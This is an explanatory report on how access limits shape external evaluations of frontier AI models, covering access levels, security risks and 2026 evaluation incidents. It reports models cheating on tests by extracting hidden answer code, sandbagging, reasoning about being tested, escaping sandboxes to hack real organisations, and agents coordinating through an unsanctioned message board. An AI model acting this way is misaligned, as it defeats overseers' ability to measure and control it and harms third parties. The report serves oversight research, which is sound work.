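# How Secure-Access Restrictions Affect the Quality of External AI Model Evaluation

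## What is external evaluation of AI models, and what do access restrictions limit?

In an external evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test it or check the company's claims about its safety. Anyone can do a little of this once a product is on sale, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release or examine its internal workings. The developer usually sets conditions on which tools they may use, how long they have, which records they may keep and which findings they may publish. These conditions can protect real secrets, but some can also keep an evaluator from finding a fault or proving it to others.

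Most of the effort in external evaluation goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes access to the model itself hardly an issue. Restrictions matter for closed models, where the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and everyone else sends in text and gets text back.

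Some evaluators work for governments. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 frontier systems. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Other evaluators are private. METR, a non-profit funded by donations, measures how much work a model can do on its own, among other things, and developers give it access and free usage. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in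 cybersecurity.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three roles for external evaluators. They can confirm that the developer's tests were sound, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. These roles require different access. An evaluator repeating the developer's test needs its exact prompts and scoring rules, while one using a new method needs more freedom to work with the model.

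### What evaluators try to find out

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort evaluations by the question they are meant to answer in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Related studies of "human uplift" measure how much a malicious person could do in practice with the model's help. Propensity tests examine what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, including whether it deceives, flatters, cheats or sabotages. Safeguard tests check whether the model's refusals and filters still work when someone tries hard to get around them.

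External evaluators can also check whether a developer's claims are true. Brundage and colleagues call checking a specific claim "verification" and use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the model and the organisation behind it. Verification can depend more on documents than on the model. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model, problems that questioning the model would not have revealed.

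### How deep the access goes

Suppose Ruth works for an outside evaluator and is testing how well a new model finds security holes in software. The model writes excellent code but finds hardly more holes than a much weaker predecessor did. She suspects that it is hiding its skill.

With *black-box access*, Ruth can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. She can rephrase the task, tell the model that nothing depends on the answer, or compare its mistakes with those of the weaker model. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information or functions, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or a limited form of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of data. Ruth could train the model on a few correctly solved problems and see whether its score jumps. *White-box access* lets her examine and work with the weights and internal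 computations, directly or through a controlled interface. She could then look for patterns of internal activity associated with deception while the model answers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted these three terms from software testing and added two more. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any process on the model indirectly, without being able to copy the weights, so deep inspection does not, in principle, require possessing them. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This might be more useful to Ruth than seeing the weights. If she learned that the developer had filtered security exploits out of the training data, her suspicion would weaken considerably.

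The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It could show that Ruth's model is answering badly on purpose. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the raw trace as black-box access because it is output, and classes access to a version of the model without harmlessness training the same way. "Black-box" access can therefore range from what an ordinary customer sees to something much more revealing.

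Writers also disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues, who also group their categories into three access levels, include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in grey-box access. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning only in de facto white-box access and above. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals. A developer that says it gave evaluators grey-box access therefore tells readers little unless it lists the functions evaluators could use.

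### The steps of an evaluation

Depth of access settles which experiments are possible. Whether an evaluator can carry one through to a credible result depends on a longer chain of work:

1. *Form a hypothesis.* Ruth notices the gap between good coding and poor hole-finding. Either the model lacks the skill, or it withholds it, or a safety filter is getting in the way.
2. *Build a test.* She needs problems the model has not met in training, and a method of elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the full extent of an ability it has. Better prompts, more attempts, helper software and fine-tuning can all serve.
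3. *Run it.* This takes computing time, a working connection and a model that stays the same from Monday to Friday.
4. *Record the result.* Ruth saves the prompts, answers, reasoning traces and settings along with the score.
5. *Repeat it.* Models answer differently from one run to the next, so she tries again, with other wordings, and looks for bugs in her own set-up.
6. *Consult others.* A security specialist reads the strangest transcripts, and a colleague tries to find an innocent explanation.
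7. *Report.* She tells the developer, and perhaps the public, what she found and how.

In practice, the steps are less orderly. When evaluators find something unexpected in the records, they usually form a new hypothesis and run a new test. A restriction that seems minor at one step can harm the evaluation at another.

The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on which records the evaluator can keep. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning traces. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was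 about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded them. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. An evaluator who could keep only the pass marks, and not the transcripts, might have published the 270-hour figure without knowing that the model had cheated.

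### Sorting the restrictions by the step they hit

The conditions that developers set fall into six groups. The table shows where each group harms an evaluation most, and what that would mean for Ruth.

| Restriction on | Typical form | Steps it hits | Effect on Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and hours | A controlled room, office hours, a fixed number of days | Build, run, repeat | She gets her first strong clue on the last afternoon |
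| Copying | No copies of code, documents or outputs | Record, consult | She leaves with a paraphrase of the suspicious trace |
| Tools | A fixed list of software; no fine-tuning; no view of internals | Build, run | She can ask for the hidden skill but cannot train it into the open |
| Retention | A duty to delete records when the work ends | Record, repeat, report | She cannot compare the next version with this one |
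| People | Named individuals only | Hypothesis, consult | The specialist who would recognise the trick never sees it |
| Publication | Confidentiality agreement, redaction, approval by the developer | Report | She may state a worry but not the evidence for it |

Limits on depth belong mostly in the row for tools. A developer can also withhold information without restricting the inspection itself, which weakens the first step because Ruth has less to build a hypothesis from. The Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That is sound security practice, but it requires someone to know beforehand what will be necessary, and in open-ended work the evaluator often finds this out halfway through.

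Some restrictions come from the evaluator rather than the developer. METR (2026) has six confidentiality levels, and at the strictest end only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, which they discuss by codename. This secrecy presumably helps METR get access to models, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could spot a mistake.

Publication terms vary widely, even for one evaluator within one year. OpenAI required review and approval of METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each redact their own non-public information from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but had no right to approve the public report.

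The groups also interact. Three days of white-box access is less useful to an evaluator who has never seen the model's internals, because they need time to build tools for studying them. Charnock and colleagues observe that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods or re-run failed tests. A copying ban, however, may do little to hinder an evaluator who can return to the same room, model and files whenever a question arises.

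### Three ways to lose quality

A restricted evaluation can miss a real problem, which evaluators call a false negative. Critics of limited access mention this failure most often. A restricted evaluation can also report a danger that does not exist, or produce a correct finding that nobody else can check.

The first two losses both occurred in an experiment close to Ruth's case. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied "sandbagging", in which a model conceals its abilities during testing. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had 160 person-hours to find those two. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and probe the models' internal activity, but in this phase they could not train the models. They caught one of the two hiders, missed the other, and wrongly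 accused all three honest models, largely because the first team had given the honest models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that made their transcripts look suspicious. The error rates will not carry over to ordinary evaluations, because the experiment used so few models and included decoys built to mislead. Still, the result suggests that poorly equipped evaluators can make false accusations as well as miss hidden abilities.

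False alarms also arise when evaluators confuse elicitation with detection, which Taylor and colleagues separate. Elicitation recovers the model's true level of ability, whatever was suppressing it. Detection determines whether the model was concealing anything. If Ruth gets a much higher score out of her model, she has learned something important about its ability, but she hasn't shown that it was concealing that ability, because honest models sometimes improve under the same treatment. To tell the two cases apart, she needs comparison models, repeated runs and a second opinion, but a short, closely guarded visit tends to leave little room for them.

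A finding that nobody can check is a different kind of loss, because the evaluator has made no mistake. Suppose Ruth is right, but her agreement obliged her to delete the transcripts, the developer has since updated the model, and her published summary mentions "indications of underperformance". If the developer disagrees, an outside reader cannot tell who is right, and the finding may change nothing. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and concedes that this is often difficult to achieve. The problem comes from the rules on copying, retention and publication rather than from tool limits, so it could remain even if the developer granted complete white-box access.

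A clean result is also hard to interpret without knowing what access the evaluator had. An evaluator could report "We found no hidden skill" after a month with the weights or after a week of sending in prompts, so Casper and colleagues want audit reports to disclose the access and methods used. At present, it is hard to rely on such disclosure. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

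Courts and legislatures have dealt for longer with the same conflict between secrecy and outside inspection. In lawsuits, experts inspect an opponent's secret source code under a judge's order, and legislators read confidential documents in rooms where they may not copy them. Both practices have left public records of what the rules prevented people from doing, although reading code or a document is simpler than experimenting on a model.

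## What could go wrong for developers who let evaluators in?

Courts and legislatures restrict inspections because secrets can leak. AI developers have the same worry, and for them a leak could be much harder to undo. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and train away its refusals, and nobody could recall the copy. If the model is good at finding security holes or explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the theft could harm the public as well as the developer.

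Evaluators pose some risks that ordinary customers don't. They often work on a model before release, when nobody is sure how dangerous it is, and often need a version with weaker safeguards. Some work for several competing developers at once, so one weak password could expose them all. An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may also learn how to defeat them, and Charnock and colleagues point out that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. They add that preventing such leaks takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release. A developer can therefore have good reasons to restrict access even if it isn't trying to hide problems with its model.

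### Seven risks, with an incident for each

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of evaluator access into seven categories and illustrate each with a real case:

- *Model theft* means obtaining a working copy of the model. A thief can take the weights, or can send the model a great many questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled its models. It alleged misuse of its ordinary customer interface rather than a break-in.
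- *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models.
- *Model manipulation* means altering the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The example is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023. But its creator started from a freely downloadable model, so the case says little about access to closed ones.
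- *Safety bypass* means getting around the model's safeguards without changing the model. In 2025, security researchers discovered that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data.
- *Accidental exposure* needs no adversary at all. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection.
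- *Credential compromise* means that someone steals an evaluator's login details. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for a chatbot made by the company Salesloft and used them to take large volumes of its business customers' data.
- *Access persistence* means that access stays open after the work has ended. The example is a contractor of Anthropic that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone. This looks more like a second case of accidental exposure, and there is no evidence that anyone misused the contents.

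Of these cases, only LLaMA involved a developer giving outsiders a model to study and then losing control of it. Meta gave the recipients the weights themselves, which is an extreme form of access. An evaluator who works through a controlled interface never holds a weights file that could end up on BitTorrent.

### How the Access-Risk Matrix rates different kinds of access

In their Access-Risk Matrix, Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, and also to "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access makes the threat meaningfully worse without being its main route, and low means the contribution is indirect or limited. The table below lists the high ratings.

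| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending prompts and seeing outputs | Safety bypass |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Settings, such as the developer's standing instructions | None |
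| Connected tools and outside systems | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

Write access, which lets someone change a model's internals, has the most high ratings. Someone with this access could remove the model's safety training or plant a backdoor. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the session, the change would affect everyone who used that model afterwards.

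This reasoning applies best to the model that the developer sells. Evaluators can usually fine-tune a separate copy, which the developer can delete afterwards. A malicious evaluator could still misuse that copy, but could not use it to poison the product. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning and full control over the weights in the same row, so their matrix probably doesn't justify refusing all fine-tuning. The order also depends on which risk the developer is worried about. For model theft, they rate reading the internals as high risk and changing them as only medium.

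Every kind of access in Hurel and colleagues' matrix carries some risk. They place querying among the least risky overall, although access to settings looks milder by a simple count of ratings. An evaluator can't alter a model by querying it, and distilling the model takes a great many queries. But querying still rates high for safety bypass, because people find jailbreaks by trying prompts. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's words may also be able to work out details of its size and architecture. Even an evaluator who only reads old test results learns where the model's weak points are.

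These ratings are expert judgements, not calculated from incident rates. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in how much access evaluators get. Still, the conclusions don't look especially favourable to developers, because Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions and want protections that fit the particular evaluation.

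### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, two months after that report came out, evaluations caused real security incidents that didn't fit the seven categories well. The models themselves caused most of the trouble. Hurel and colleagues had mentioned that a model might misbehave without a human attacker, but they limited their analysis to risks that people cause or amplify.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first incident to become public. Models got around the controls on an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and no outside evaluator was involved.

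The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models reached the internet through a test environment belonging to the evaluator Irregular, then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them.

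Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with several models. In 10 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. An Anthropic model took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. The investigation found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

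These were failures of containment rather than secrecy. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that any customer's data leaked. Even so, the incidents strengthen the case for some restrictions. One evaluator's faulty set-up affected models from three competing developers, and the faults were hard to spot because they showed up in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. But the incidents do little to justify keeping evaluators out. OpenAI's models broke out of a test that OpenAI was running itself, and Anthropic accepted that better checks of its own could have caught the problem at Irregular.

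### How the rules changed afterwards

On August 4, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to third-party testing, but no new rules. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover isolation, the handling of login details, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and the reporting of incidents.

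Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was more specific about the company's own research. It described stricter isolation for all cyber-related work, along with automated monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include giving the developer time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI started a pilot programme for evaluators in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. It isn't clear whether the summer's incidents were the reason for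 the tighter restrictions.

Evaluators tightened their own rules too. Semafor's source said Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests until it had a new containment process. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most work around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring.

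These precautions were reasonable, but cutting off internet access to prevent harm also makes a false negative more likely. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A model that fails in a sealed network might succeed once it can look up a technique or download a tool.

### Which restrictions answer which risk?

A ban on copying is a good defence against the theft of weights. The file is large, the evaluator rarely needs to take it away, and a secure enclave or controlled interface may allow deep tests without handing it over. The ban does much less against distillation, which can train another model on the answers to ordinary test questions. A developer can cap the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns in them, but a low cap allows fewer repeated runs and makes the results less certain.

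A copying ban does even less to stop someone remembering what they saw. Suppose Ruth, the evaluator from the earlier example, reads how a developer filtered its training data. If the method is simple, she will remember it without notes. If she tests a competitor's model the following month, she might accidentally give it away through her questions. Charnock and colleagues raise this possibility for evaluators who work with several developers. A confidentiality agreement gives her a reason to be careful, but she could still reveal the method by accident. The developer could show her less, which would weaken the evaluation, or bar her from working for competitors, which would be a serious loss in a field with few experts.

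Safety bypasses call for a different approach, because finding them is often the evaluator's job and forbidding the search would defeat the purpose of the test. It makes more sense to delay publishing the details until the developer has had time to fix the problem, as long as the delay has an end date.

Deleting records reduces the risk of accidental exposure, but it can also hide a security failure. Anthropic discovered the incidents in July by reviewing old transcripts, and the earliest dated from April. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. If Anthropic and Irregular had deleted everything at the end of each test, the intrusions might never have been discovered.

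Stolen credentials and access left open after an evaluation are the easiest risks to deal with. Strong login checks and accounts that expire automatically hinder an evaluator very little, provided the developer will reopen an account when someone needs to repeat a test. Hurel and colleagues list further controls for each risk. Secrecy rules, however, do little to prevent models from attacking real systems. A properly isolated network, or someone watching the runs, would have helped in 2026.

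### How many evaluators have leaked secrets?

Neither the cases that Hurel and colleagues collected nor the evaluation incidents disclosed in 2026 include a documented leak by an evaluator working under contract on a closed model. If the researchers who received LLaMA count as evaluators, that model's leak is the only case in these sources.

That is only partly reassuring. Hurel and colleagues warn that developers disclose few incidents, and a developer might prefer to settle a leak quietly. Few outsiders have had access to the most valuable secrets, so few could have leaked them. Existing restrictions may also have prevented some leaks. If an expert passed on an idea from memory, probably nobody could prove it. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely, which seems right for the kinds of access evaluators have had so far. The record is much weaker evidence of what would happen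 if dozens of organisations could work directly with the weights.

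## How much access do evaluators get, and how much do the rules require?

In 2025 and 2026, outside evaluators of closed models mostly sent prompts to a model and read its responses. The better arrangements also gave them the model's raw reasoning, a version with weaker safeguards, and written answers from the developer about how it trained the model. Evaluators had anywhere from less than a week to about a month. Published standards generally call for more than this, but they give developers a lot of discretion over how much is enough.

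METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports. Twelve were produced in partnership with a developer, and all of those cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### METR's access to OpenAI's models

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a useful baseline. According to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, METR had three weeks and could read the model's reasoning traces in some of its tests. An automated monitor searched 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. When METR's staff read traces themselves, they noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested. In one run, it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

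OpenAI also answered what METR called an "assurance checklist". It stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. An evaluator can't easily verify these statements by prompting the model, so METR was taking the word of the company it was evaluating. The answers still made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

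METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and keep running outside human control. It also said that it had taken no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests, although it thought this was probably well beyond current models. METR added that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because the dangers it was studying can arise while a developer is using a model internally, before any outsider sees it.

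In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard confidentiality agreement, again with reasoning traces and a checklist. OpenAI added to the checklist that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model couldn't perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it had not independently verified any of the statements and had assumed they were true.

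METR also left out most of a threat it had considered for GPT-5, which was that the model could sabotage work inside the developer. It did so partly because a convincing assessment of the new model might need "much deeper engagement and collaboration with the developer". Readers can easily overlook this effect of limited access, because a missing question is harder to notice than a weak answer.

Access improved in 2026. In the pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information, including how they used models internally, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment"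 (a group of agents running without human knowledge). A test limited to models about to be released could easily have missed this, because the companies were already using the agents.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the model, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, but warned that if later models appeared to misbehave less, they might simply have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thought a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

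OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face led to a different kind of access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

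The original plan allowed only two days. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300, all of which included raw reasoning.

The extra data changed the investigators' account of what had happened. At first they thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had organised much of the others' work. They also took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the runs that had produced them. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant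 activity, which they could not have claimed for the first set of transcripts.

OpenAI was generous in other ways. Nine of its researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth. The company gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free model use and eventually raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. It also turned off the cybersecurity filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had interfered with the analysis.

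But the investigators could not query the model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems. They had to request any further datasets, and OpenAI supplied several.

The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13. OpenAI chose the dates and added one of the questions. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The Decoder reports that METR's requirements for a thorough investigation included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts or reconstructing the environments, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.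 OpenAI allowed the interviews and gave access to most of the transcripts, but not to the main model or the training data.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in its result. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR stood by its main conclusions but had less confidence in them than it would have had if the incident had been simpler.

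The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This shows a gap in the usual arrangements, because a rule that gives evaluators access only before a release might never have led anyone to examine the model.

### Apollo Research and the government institutes

Apollo Research's access to GPT-5 was narrower. OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning but limited how much it could request at a time. Apollo ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples and found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 28% for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. The ordinary model's reasoning often considered the purpose of a test, which made it harder to tell whether the model was not inclined to deceive or was behaving well to pass. From the final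 answers alone, Apollo would have had much less reason to doubt the 4% figure.

Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, METR had three weeks with GPT-5.

The government institutes have had deeper access for testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They also shared details of the filters' design, known vulnerabilities, content policies and the scores the filters assigned. Unlike a refusal alone, the scores show how close a prompt came to getting through, so an evaluator can see which changes to the wording bring it closer. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work with concrete improvements to its systems. This is OpenAI's own account, but it suggests that sharing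 these details can be worth the risk to the company.

### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Terms such as "pre-release access" could describe any of these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make comparison easier. Every level includes everything in the one before it, so the table lists only what each level adds.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs; reasoning traces; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; filter responses | Full view and control of internal activity; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to filters |
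| Training | Main topics included and excluded; intended behaviour | Nothing further | Detailed contents of datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data | Design of the software around the model |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
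| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Exact filter thresholds; safety training data; staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The short labels are a little misleading. AL1 stands for "black-box model access and minimal information", but it would give many evaluators more than they get now. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 amounted to about 15 business days, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fewer than five. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had allowed more than 20. Some evaluations of major new models have therefore had less time than AL1, the lowest level, which Charnock and colleagues intend for minor updates and low-risk models.

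An evaluation can also reach different levels in different rows. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR read transcripts of OpenAI's internal tests, which belong in AL3, but it had only six days and couldn't query the main model. Charnock and colleagues accept such mixtures and suggest that a developer worried about revealing its methods could offer deeper access to the model instead of more information. But they think one kind of access can't fully replace another. For instance, a complete description of the training data may not help an evaluator find a hidden trigger that shows up only in the model's internal activity.

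They describe AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They argue that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures can address the remaining risks. Developers have already offered fine-tuning, word probabilities and some control over sampling in various settings. This shows that the technology exists, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could safely offer all of these together on an unreleased model, where fine-tuning might bring out dangerous abilities that nobody has yet measured.

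Still, AL2 seems a reasonable target for the most capable models. METR expected in 2025 that evaluators might need fine-tuning for stronger elicitation as models approached dangerous levels of ability. Yet the access METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol ten months later included neither fine-tuning nor word probabilities.

### Has anyone outside a developer had white-box access?

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that such access helps came from models whose weights the researchers had. In terms published later that year for the four-company pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face investigation, METR describes access to raw reasoning, special model versions and internal records, but not to weights or internal activity.

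METR is only one evaluator, and a government institute could have deeper access under an unpublished agreement. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information and that actual practice may differ. Their finding is best read as meaning that no white-box pilot has been made public.

### What counts as "appropriate" access?

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code allows three standards for judging what is appropriate. "Best practice" means what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. "State of the art" goes beyond that, and developers may also use "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these standards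 to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but warn that meeting either of the first two isn't necessarily enough to comply.

Some of the Code's provisions are more concrete. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for an evaluation, for most evaluation methods and serious risks. Developers must also give evaluation teams training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. Where outsiders monitor a model after release, the developer must give them the model's reasoning traces and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

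Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same versions before release, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. A developer could object that a leak before release would also reveal an unannounced product. But evaluators can do the most good before release, when the developer can still delay or change the model.

Suppose Ruth, the evaluator who suspects a model of hiding its skill at finding security holes, asks to fine-tune it. The developer refuses and offers her four weeks of prompting with full reasoning traces. She could argue that under the Code, evaluators should draw out a model's full abilities, and that prompting may not be enough if the model is sandbagging. The developer could reply that other companies don't offer fine-tuning either, so its offer matches best practice. The word "appropriate" doesn't settle their disagreement. If common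 practice sets the standard, developers can keep it low by all restricting access in the same way.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Ruth's request looks stronger under this wording, because she can point to the characteristic she is testing and explain why prompts won't reveal it. The standard also recommends sharing a model's standing instructions, details of its training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. It recommends fine-tuning access when ordinary users can fine-tune the model, which is sensible for judging what customers could do but doesn't help much with a closed model that may be hiding its abilities.

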